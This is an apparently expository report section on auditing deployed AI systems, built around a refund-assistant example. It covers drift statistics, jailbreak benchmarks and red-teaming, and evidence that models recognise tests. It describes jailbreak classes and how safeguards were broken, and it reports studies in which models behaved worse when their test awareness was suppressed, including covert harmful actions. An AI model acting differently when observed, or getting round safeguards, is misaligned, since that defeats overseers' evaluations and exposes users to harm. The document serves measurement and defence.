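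The shop tracks five indicators, so it has to make each test stricter to keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5%. With sequential tests, the simplest way is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests, which here raises it to 100. Each test then needs about 1,177 cases to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, about 50% more than if the shop ran only one test.

Splitting the requests into groups requires many more reviews, because each group receives only a part of them. Suppose the shop monitors 30 combinations of product and language. The threshold rises to 600, and each group needs about 1,635 reviewed cases before the alarm sounds. If the groups are equally large, the total is about 49,000 reviews, or almost three years at 50 a day.

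Pooling groups can hide a failure in one of them, as with the requests in Polish. Li introduced a drop in quality in one topic and on one measure, where the cheap judge could not detect it. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the drop, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the cases, but a monitor that tested each topic separately did so at the same review budgets. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, applies the same principle to monitoring rules that an AI model proposes, and requires separate evidence for the events that the designers most wanted to protect, alongside the overall success rate.

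The shop can keep costs down by reviewing extra cases only from the few groups named in its certificate. It can use cheap checks to monitor the remaining groups, as long as an alarm from these checks only triggers more reviews.

### An index that misleads on small samples

Many monitoring dashboards use the population stability index (PSI), a measure that banks have long applied to credit scores. It sorts old and new data into categories and compares their shares. If *pᵢ* is the old share of category *i* and *qᵢ* the new one, the index is

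PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

It is 0 when the shares are equal. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.25 as a major change, whatever the number of cases.

The population stability index, a measure of drift, can be high by chance when samples are small. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) divided 150 answers from three language models to questions about gifts into 15 groups, then compared the first five answers in each group with the last five. The median index was 0.63, even though all the answers were collected within 36 minutes and a real change was unlikely. With only five answers on each side, the index reaches 0.72 if four of the first five fall into one of two categories and two of the last five do.

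Żatuchin contrasts this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and flagged none of the 15 groups. The contrast is weaker than it looks because, with five answers on each side and a correction for 15 tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not have flagged a group even if every late answer had differed from every early one. The same study also ran a better check, shuffling early and late answers within each group, and found no sign of a change either (*p* = 0.26).

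Larger samples helped both measures. On 180 sets of answers to politically neutral questions, with 50 answers in each half, the index flagged one set and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged none. Żatuchin advises at least 20 answers per half. That is probably too few for an operator who uses the 0.25 rule. With five equally common categories and 20 cases on each side, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.4, and reducing that to 0.05 takes about 160 cases on each side. The study uses repeated questions instead of customer traffic and corrects serious data errors in its first version, and its author is affiliated with a company that sells a related product. But the problem with the index follows from its formula, and anyone can confirm it with a null test on their own data.

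### Evidence from real services

Most results so far come from recorded data into which researchers introduced a change. Nirujan and colleagues searched six databases and other sources for practical ways to keep AI systems responsible in production, and selected 44 studies. Many of these propose a design or prototype, but fewer test it in realistic production or over a long period. The two reviewers often disagreed about which studies qualified, so the selection is somewhat uncertain. Medicine is often the motivation, but Prinster and colleagues, whose main example is sepsis, still list use in real healthcare settings as future work.

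Żatuchin provides figures on unplanned drift in a commercial service, using answers that other researchers had collected from ChatGPT. They had asked it 62 political questions 100 times under each of five instructions about which political views to adopt. When Żatuchin compared the first 50 rounds with the last 50, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 16% of the 310 combinations. Nearly all of these came from the default setting and the moderate instructions, while the radical ones produced at most one flag each. The test flagged none of the 180 neutral sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the answers seem to have changed during the collection. However, the data came from fixed questions rather than customer use and did not include a count of failures.

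A field trial of a resilience signal would have to report how many live cases people reviewed, how many alarms sounded, how many were false, and how long real failures went unnoticed. Hospitals that use AI to read scans would be a good place to run one, because specialists already confirm many of the findings later.

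## Measuring resistance to new attacks over time

Few of the requests the refund assistant receives are serious attacks, so live monitoring reveals little about how well the assistant resists fraud. To measure this, the shop has to run its own attacks on the assistant, and the results go out of date as attackers learn new methods.

### How an unchanged system becomes less safe

Suppose the assistant withstands every attack the shop tries in January. In March somebody posts a new trick on a forum, and by April any customer who copies it gets a refund. Attackers have learned something new, but the weights, prompt and payment tools haven't changed since January, so the digest still matches the certificate and the probe set raises no alarm.

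In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published an unusually clear example, although the target was an ordinary computer network. AISI simulated an invented company's network and had AI models try to break into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

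The test favoured the attackers because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router setting made the protected machines easier to reach. It therefore doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But a certificate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have become worthless when the next model arrived, even though the network hadn't changed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

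Attacks on language systems fall into classes according to the kind of weakness they exploit. Known classes include role-playing, misdirection, disguised text, and instructions hidden in material the system reads. New wordings within a known class appear all the time, and a good defence should handle most of them. New classes are rarer but more dangerous, because defences built for the old classes may not work against them at all.

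### Three measures and the attackers they assume

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the method. The tester puts hazardous requests to a system, first plainly and then combined with publicly known attacks. The same automated judge marks both sets of answers, since a stricter judge in the second round would look like a successful attack. The result is

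Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that jailbreak attacks reduced the share of safe answers by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, and by 25.27 points across five systems that also accept images. On a five-step scale, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade under attack than without it. Of these, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The test covers only single prompts in English, and the results don't name the systems, so nobody can look up a particular product. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 but still lists the 2025 draft on its benchmark page.

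Reporting only the gap would be misleading. A system that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of only 10 but performs worse both with and without attacks. The gap can also shrink over time because ordinary behaviour has deteriorated. Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. If nine attacks in ten never work and the tenth always does, the gap may be only 10 points, but an attacker who knows the tenth will succeed every time. Despite its name, the Resilience Gap measures only robustness, not how quickly a system recovers.

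FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker then chose another 500 combinations by hand. In July 2026 the team published results for four flagship models.

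| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These prices depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The prices also depend on how cost is defined. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a figure of $24. Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding a first attack and confirming that it works reliably would cost $206 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before testing it fully, and $954 for one who tests every candidate fully. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every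 change of settings they tried, so it is more reliable than the prices.

The $14,000 figure has a different basis, because the search found no universal jailbreak whose cost could be measured. Timm and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the success rate, much as the auditor did for refund failures, and convert it into the expected cost of continuing to search at random. They report the same limit, $14,200, wherever they found no universal jailbreak for a model in a domain, including biology for Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to break overall. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the defence.

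Other researchers would measure the effort behind an attack in computation instead of money. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that two attacks with the same number of queries can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they require.

AISI measures how long its experts need to break a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke both with universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By then, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. The Decoder reports that AISI needed about six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026.

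Expert time accounts for an attacker who studies each refusal and tries something else, which the other two measures leave out. But Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attack team, calls it a "pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the example of a model that resisted for about five hours on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. A certificate that states a time therefore has to name the kind of request it applies to.

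A single timing is also a noisy measurement. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. The times needed to break two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of *r* or more, in either direction, with probability 2/(1 + *r*). Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 5% of comparisons. The newer system withstood the public attacks, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

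| Measure | Assumed attacker | Why results from different dates may not be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience Gap | Copies published attacks and does not adapt | Developers block the published attacks |
| Cost to find a reusable attack | Combines known building blocks with a ready-made toolkit | Prices, toolkits and attackers' skill change |
| Expert time | Is skilled, persistent and able to adapt | The experts learn and get better tools |

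*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The shop could cheaply score its refund assistant on known attacks every week and hire experts a few times a year.

### Running a fixed and a refreshed attack set

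On all three measures, a worse result in June than in January could mean either that the system has become weaker or that the attacks have become stronger. The shop can tell which by keeping two sets of attacks. A fixed attack set never changes, so a different score on it suggests that the system has changed. A refreshed attack set adds new attacks as they appear, so its score reflects current threats.

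Suppose the shop tests its assistant with 500 attacks in January and a refreshed set of 500 in June, and updates the assistant in between. The table shows the share of attacks each version withstands.

| | January attacks | June attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 92% | 80% |
| June version | 88% | 74% |

The shop's published score falls 18 points, from 92% to 74%. On the January attacks, the new version scores 4 points lower than the old one, which leaves 14 points for the change of attacks. Doing the calculation in the other order gives a different split. The new attacks lower the old version's score by 12 points, and on those attacks the new version scores 6 points lower than the old one.

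Neither order is more correct, so the shop can average them. The changed system then accounts for (4 + 6)/2 = 5 points and the changed attacks for (14 + 12)/2 = 13 points. If *S*(*v*, *a*) is the score of version *v* on attack set *a*, the system's part is

½ × {[*S*(old, old) − *S*(new, old)] + [*S*(old, new) − *S*(new, new)]}.

Without the upper right cell, which shows how the old version performs against the new attacks, the shop could easily make the wrong decision. Many operators would skip this test because customers no longer use the old version. Suppose the January version withstands only 60% of the June attacks. Without knowing this, a manager who sees the published score drop by 18 points might blame the update and restore the old version, which would cut resistance to current attacks from 74% to 60%.

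It is just as easy to mistake a decline for an improvement. Suppose the June version withstands 96% of the fixed set of January attacks, a gain of 4 points, because its developers have blocked those particular wordings. If the old version withstands 80% of the June attacks and the new one 74%, the update has made the assistant weaker against current attacks.

Timm and colleagues made such a comparison by running the same attacks on two versions of Grok. Of the attacks the expert chose, 10 were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Because the attacks were the same, the difference must come from the systems or from chance. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology.

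Detecting small differences takes many attacks. If the 500 January attacks were independent, the fall from 92% to 88% would have a 95% margin of about ±3.7 points, so it would be barely statistically significant. Comparing the two versions attack by attack would narrow the margin, while including many variants of one trick would widen it, as paraphrases do in a probe set. The shop should run each attack several times and use the same judge, settings and number of attempts for both versions.

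The way testers collect new attacks can also bias the comparison. If they search for weaknesses in the June version, they will keep the attacks that work on it, and many of these will fail on the January version only because nobody adapted them to it. The January version then looks stronger than it is. Testers can make the comparison fairer by spending the same effort attacking each version, or by using attacks developed against other systems.

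Old versions may also disappear, as two of the four models in Facchini's audit did. The shop could then keep a reference system, such as a small model with published weights that it stores and runs itself. If the reference system's score falls from 70% to 58% when the attack set changes, the new attacks are harder to resist, though the difference may not be the same for the shop's own assistant.

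A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers know it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public attacks to work less well because providers patch widely circulated ones, though rewording an attack can often still exploit the same weakness. A rising score on a public set may therefore mean only that somebody has blocked those prompts. The shop should keep its fixed set private and use it mainly to detect when the assistant has become worse. Once the assistant withstands nearly every attack in the set, the shop can start a second fixed set and run both for a few months so that the two series of scores overlap.

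F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a security vendor's monthly index, shows how hard it can be to interpret changes in a single score. Between May and June 2026, one of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 91.03 to 73.31, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. Similar drops at two unrelated companies in the same month might suggest that the test had changed. On the vendor's separate index for agents, the Qwen model's score moved by less than half a point. F5 Labs announced a new attack in October 2025, but in its June notes it described the drops without giving a cause. Its February 2026 table also repeats the April figures, which is another reason to be cautious about the numbers. Outsiders could determine the cause only if F5 Labs ran both the old and new attacks on the same model versions.

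### Where new classes of attack come from

The quality of a refreshed set depends on the supply of new attacks, many of which come from red teams, people whose job is to attack a system before criminals do. AISI reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's team shares its findings with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back.

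Automated search can supplement the human experts. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company planned to continue the search while the model was in use. Continued searching suits a refreshed set well, because a search against the live system can detect both new attacks and weakened defences.

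Bounties pay outsiders to report attacks. These outsiders have different habits and ideas from the company's own team, but their willingness to report an attack depends on the size of the reward. For example, a fraudster who can make €4,000 a day from an attack will not sell it to the company for €500.

Other reports come from researchers who were not hired to test the system. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon demonstrated a jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. The US Commerce Department responded with a directive that led Anthropic to shut off access (F5, 2026). When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that, according to F5, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests but also flagged some legitimate requests.

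The case also shows that the cost measure can miss attacks that matter. Anthropic described the attack as narrow, so it would probably not have counted as universal. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak when they tested the same model two weeks after its return. A narrow attack can still be serious enough for a government to act, so a claim about universal jailbreaks should come with a list of specific failures the operator considers unacceptable.

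A low number of reports from outsiders is weak evidence that few attacks exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix them once they know. An operator that publishes no contact address, or threatens people who report attacks, will receive fewer reports even though its system is no safer.

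The shop's own records can reveal attacks that no tester thought of. If the accounts department finds 40 unauthorised refunds, most of them to customer accounts less than a week old, staff can read the related conversations and look for a common trick. Such incident data are valuable because they prove that the attack works on the real system, but they come late and leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

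Clusters of unusual traffic can give an earlier warning. A program can group similar messages using the same kind of comparison that Leshin and colleagues' monitor uses for answers. If one group grows from three messages a day to 60 and most of its senders receive refunds, someone should read the messages. Many clusters will be harmless, like the messages about cracked screens after the shop began to sell phones. An attacker who words the messages differently for each account may not produce a cluster at all.

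The shop can roughly estimate how many classes of attack it has missed by hiring two red teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 classes that work, the other finds 10, and six classes appear in both sets. The second team has found half of the first team's classes. If it also found half of all classes, there are 10 / 0.5 = 20 in total. The teams together have found 16, so they have missed about four. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy classes, and the estimate cannot include classes invented later.

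### How a new attack enters the test

OpenAI's procedure for reported jailbreaks is to reproduce them, put a defence in place and test again, as OpenAI explains in its preview card for GPT-5.6. A resilience signal needs some extra steps, so that the attack improves the measurement as well as the defence:

1. Testers reproduce the attack on the current configuration and record how often it works.
2. They decide whether it belongs to a known class or needs a new one.
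3. They write variants that use the same weakness in different words. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend turning each discovery into a reusable template.
4. They give half of the variants to the people who repair the system and keep the other half secret.
5. They run all the variants on the repaired version and on older ones, then add them to the refreshed set with the date of discovery.

The secret half shows whether the repair fixes the weakness or only blocks the wording the developers saw. Suppose the repaired assistant withstands all 50 variants the developers saw but only 30 of the 50 they did not. Its resistance to this class of attack is then 60%, but the shop would have reported 100% if it had tested only the shared variants.

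The number of variants tested in each attack class can distort an overall score. Suppose the assistant withstands 460 of 500 old attacks, or 92%, and none of the attacks in a new class. Adding 50 variants of the new class lowers the score to 84%, while adding 500 lowers it to 46%, although the assistant is equally weak in both cases. The shop should therefore report a separate score for each class and set each class's weight before it sees the results. AISI found a related problem in tests of AI monitors and warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make such tests misleading.

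A new class of attack should trigger a test even when the system has not changed. Goel and colleagues recommend re-evaluation after a model update, a shift in the domain of use, or the emergence of new attack classes. A shop that tested only after its own updates would have had no reason to test in April, when the forum trick was emptying its account.

### Why zero successes prove so little

In the audit, 299 clean cases of ordinary refund requests supported a failure rate below 1%, but that bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. It doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't choose them at random.

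All 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 failed, but many working attacks could still exist. The result puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate of attacks the toolkit generates at random. Timm and colleagues estimate that the toolkit's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. An attacker needs only one that works, and 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000.

The automated judge's errors add to the uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but they expect the ranking of the models to stay the same.

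An adaptive attacker also learns from failures. A lock with five ten-digit dials has 100,000 combinations, so a thief who guesses at random will probably need tens of thousands of attempts. If the lock clicks whenever one dial is right, a thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 50 attempts. An auditor who watched 1,000 random guesses fail would learn almost nothing about how well the lock resists a thief who uses the clicks. An AI system can similarly reveal useful information when it refuses requests, through the wording of its refusals or through which requests it lets pass.

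Timm and colleagues left out attack methods that adapt to the target, citing their cost, but they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. Timm and colleagues found none in GPT-5.6 Sol after its release. The results are compatible, because OpenAI had by then blocked the attacks that AISI reported and the later test used only fixed scripts. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard entry would greatly underestimate what a determined expert could do.

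The shop can still make a claim about an adaptive attacker if it states how much effort the testers spent. Suppose three experts attack the assistant for 40 hours each and find no reusable attack. If their chance of success was the same in every hour, the shop can be 95% confident that equally skilled people would need at least 40 hours on average to find one. An honest report would state the hours, the experts' level of skill and access, and the date. The estimate no longer applies once attackers have better tools.

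### NIST's argument about guardrails, and the reply

Guardrails are the rules and filters that should stop an AI system from doing something forbidden. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every possible prompt. His proof implies that no amount of testing and patching can make a claim of resistance to new attacks unconditional. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from June 2026, explains the idea.

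The proof extends a method that the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system that has a finite number of basic rules and can express arithmetic contains true statements that nobody can prove within it. Mathematicians can add such a statement as a new rule, but the enlarged system will contain other true statements that nobody can prove within it. Vassilev treats guardrails as a finite system of this kind. Developers can add a rule against a prompt that gets past the guardrails, but another prompt will get past the enlarged set. The problem is worse in practice because people can hide a harmful intention in human language in practically unlimited ways.

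No system can therefore be certified to "withstand all attacks". But the result only establishes that a successful prompt exists, not how to find one or how much effort that would take. A shop would treat a system whose weak points take ten minutes to find very differently from one whose weak points take ten years, though both are imperfect. The argument also applies mainly to rules that require interpreting language. If the payment software caps payouts at the price of the order, no wording can change that cap, although a fraudster could still obtain a false refund within it.

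Vassilev concludes that defenders should search constantly for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford.

Recovery time matters to that calculation as much as the cost of the search. Suppose a fraudster spends €14,000 finding a working trick, which then brings in €4,000 a day from 50 refunds of €80 each. The fraudster makes €26,000 if the shop takes ten days to stop the trick, but loses €10,000 if the shop stops it after one day. The fraudster profits only if the trick works for more than three and a half days, so faster detection can make an attack unprofitable even when the guardrails are no stronger.

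There are good objections to relying on cost. One attacker may pay for the search and post the result, which everyone else can then use for free until the shop fixes the vulnerability. The search also gets cheaper. If its cost fell by the same proportion as the median cost of breaking into AISI's simulated network did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, it would drop from €14,000 to about €5,500, and an attacker would recover that in less than a day and a half. Some attackers, such as hostile states, do not need to make a profit.

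Making one system harder to attack may also send the attacker to another. That is good for the shop if the fraudster tries a competitor instead. It helps the public much less when the danger is information about weapons, because an attacker can get what one model refuses from a weaker one, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues. AISI makes a more modest case for strong safeguards on the most capable systems, which is that they can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare.

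## Checking that test results match the system people use

The refund shop could run every test described so far and still publish a false signal. Its testers might reach a different system from the one customers use, or the right system might behave better during a test than it does with customers.

### When testers reach a different system

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots answered voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. In one answer about Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines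 later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the testers had used its API for part of the research, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found the results similar.

Comparing the two routes is the right way to settle such a dispute, but a finding that their results are "comparable" means little without the number of questions. If the true error rate were one in three through the API and one in four on the website, the testers would need about 460 questions on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for comparing two versions. With 100 questions on each, they would detect it only about a quarter of the time. An error rate of one in four on the website would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

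Meta made the same objection in 2024, when a spokesperson called the analysis in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* "meaningless" because it relied on APIs. Meta argued that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions. Proof News pointed out that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. Both arguments have merit, because the company's own chatbot and an app built on its API are different deployed systems. A certificate should therefore specify how the auditor accessed the system.

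Kirgis and colleagues found that the differences between API and website results went in opposite directions for two ChatGPT models, so no fixed correction can convert an API result into a website result. The largest gap was in referrals to outside help, which ChatGPT-4o gave 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The measurements took a lot of work because research assistants had to copy every message into the chat window by hand.

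Test results can also depend on the account used. For States United's *AI and Elections* (August 2026), testers used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every condition, the services were inconsistent in directing voters to their state's official election website.

The refund shop can save money by running its large test through the API and repeating only a random sample of its questions through the customer chat. It should compare the two answers to each question, and repeat the comparison whenever the chat software changes, because the difference between the API and the chat may change too.

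### What signed records and hardware attestation prove

A signed configuration record lets outsiders check which version the operator says it is running. The operator computes the configuration's digest, adds the date, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the operator issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. But a dishonest operator could sign a record for the certified version and serve customers a cheaper one.

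Hardware attestation makes this kind of fraud harder by giving the signing job to a chip in the server. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the chip computes a digest of the software as it loads.
2. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip signs the digest and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the digest with the one on the certificate.

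The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. If the check succeeds, the auditor knows that a genuine chip recorded the certified software on that server, but not whether the software behaves well. For example, attestation would still succeed if the certified assistant misreads the refund policy in Polish.

The proof also covers only what the chip measured. If the server loads the prompt or the model's weights later, the operator has to add them to the measurement separately. A product database on another machine can change without affecting the digest. A routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025 could send some customers to a different server while the attested server keeps passing every check. Ruling this out would require each customer's encrypted connection to end inside an attested machine, with the connection's key included in the signed report.

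Attestation also has drawbacks. The provider needs suitable chips and has to publish a digest for every release, and encryption may slow the system down. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the protection. The refund shop can't set up attestation itself because it rents its model. If its provider doesn't offer it, the shop has to rely on the statistical checks for silent changes.

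*Conformance as a Distribution* recommends that a platform, such as a cloud company, check the configuration, so that the organisation deploying the system can't approve its own undeclared changes. This is less convincing when the cloud company also sells the model, and deVadoss, who wrote the proposal, leaves open who would supervise the platforms.

### How well models recognise tests

Even if testers reach the same software that people use, it may behave differently when the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked questions such as whether the conversation had a practical purpose or was an assessment.

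The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The models also rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those by other companies' models, so the choice of "real" examples could change the ranking. Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. Their reading assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

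Researchers often use a simpler measure, counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, AISI used both measures to test an early version. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing.

| AISI's measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
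|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model was the best at recognising tests, but counting only mentions would have made it seem the least aware of being tested.

A model's activations can also distinguish tests from real conversations when its replies show no sign of this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In each model, at least one layer's activations separated the two clearly better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of the model's replies contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal reading and the written signs never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than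 a random direction would give. A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning would therefore miss much of this recognition.

Recognising a test distorts its result only if the system then behaves differently. Suppose the refund assistant treats 80% of test requests and 20% of real ones as tests, which corresponds to a score of 0.80. It wrongly pays 2% of the requests it takes to be real and 0.8% of those it takes to be tests. The auditor would then measure a failure rate of 1.04%, while customers experienced 1.76%. If the failure rate on requests it takes to be tests were 1.8% instead, the two figures would be 1.84% and 1.96%, a difference few auditors would care about.

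### How much recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments found that a model's awareness of being tested substantially affects its behaviour. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful actions became more common when this awareness was removed and rarer when it was added.

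*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, who found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6. In a broad automated audit, suppressing one direction that separates tests from conversations moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. Suppressing other directions linked to awareness of being tested had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Scores on biology questions did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge. These last two results are less reassuring than they seem, because when Anthropic checked the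 blackmail test, internal signs of awareness were still fairly common after suppression.

Other researchers found little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this had at most small effects on the models' answers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers cut sentences about being tested from a Qwen model's reasoning and let it continue. The refusal rate was 3.94 percentage points higher when a sentence about a safety test was kept than when it was cut. For sentences about a capability test, the difference was 0.77 points and not statistically significant. The researchers warn against treating even the larger difference as causal, because the two groups of continuations may differ in other ways.

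Kaplan also looked for the problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, whose questions are easy to recognise as a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is mildly reassuring for those two small models, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Knecht and colleagues changed what a model writes about being tested, while Anthropic changed a model's internal state. If internal recognition and written mentions are only weakly linked, as Heidari and colleagues found, a model may still recognise a test after the sentence mentioning it is deleted. Knecht and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that mentioning a test has little influence on the answers of the models they studied, but weaker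 evidence that recognising it has little influence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise advises researchers to study separately whether a model recognises a test, mentions it and acts on it.

The effect may also depend on the task. A multiple-choice question leaves less room for different behaviour than a long assignment in which an agent can act secretly. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. An auditor therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a safety margin to every test result.

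### How evaluators have responded

In January 2026, Apollo Research received two early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published Apollo's statement that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Declining was the responsible decision, and it corresponds to the result "unknown" in a resilience signal.

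AISI found few such mentions in its own tests of an early version of the same model, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the test. A certificate that lists a low rate should therefore identify the test that produced it.

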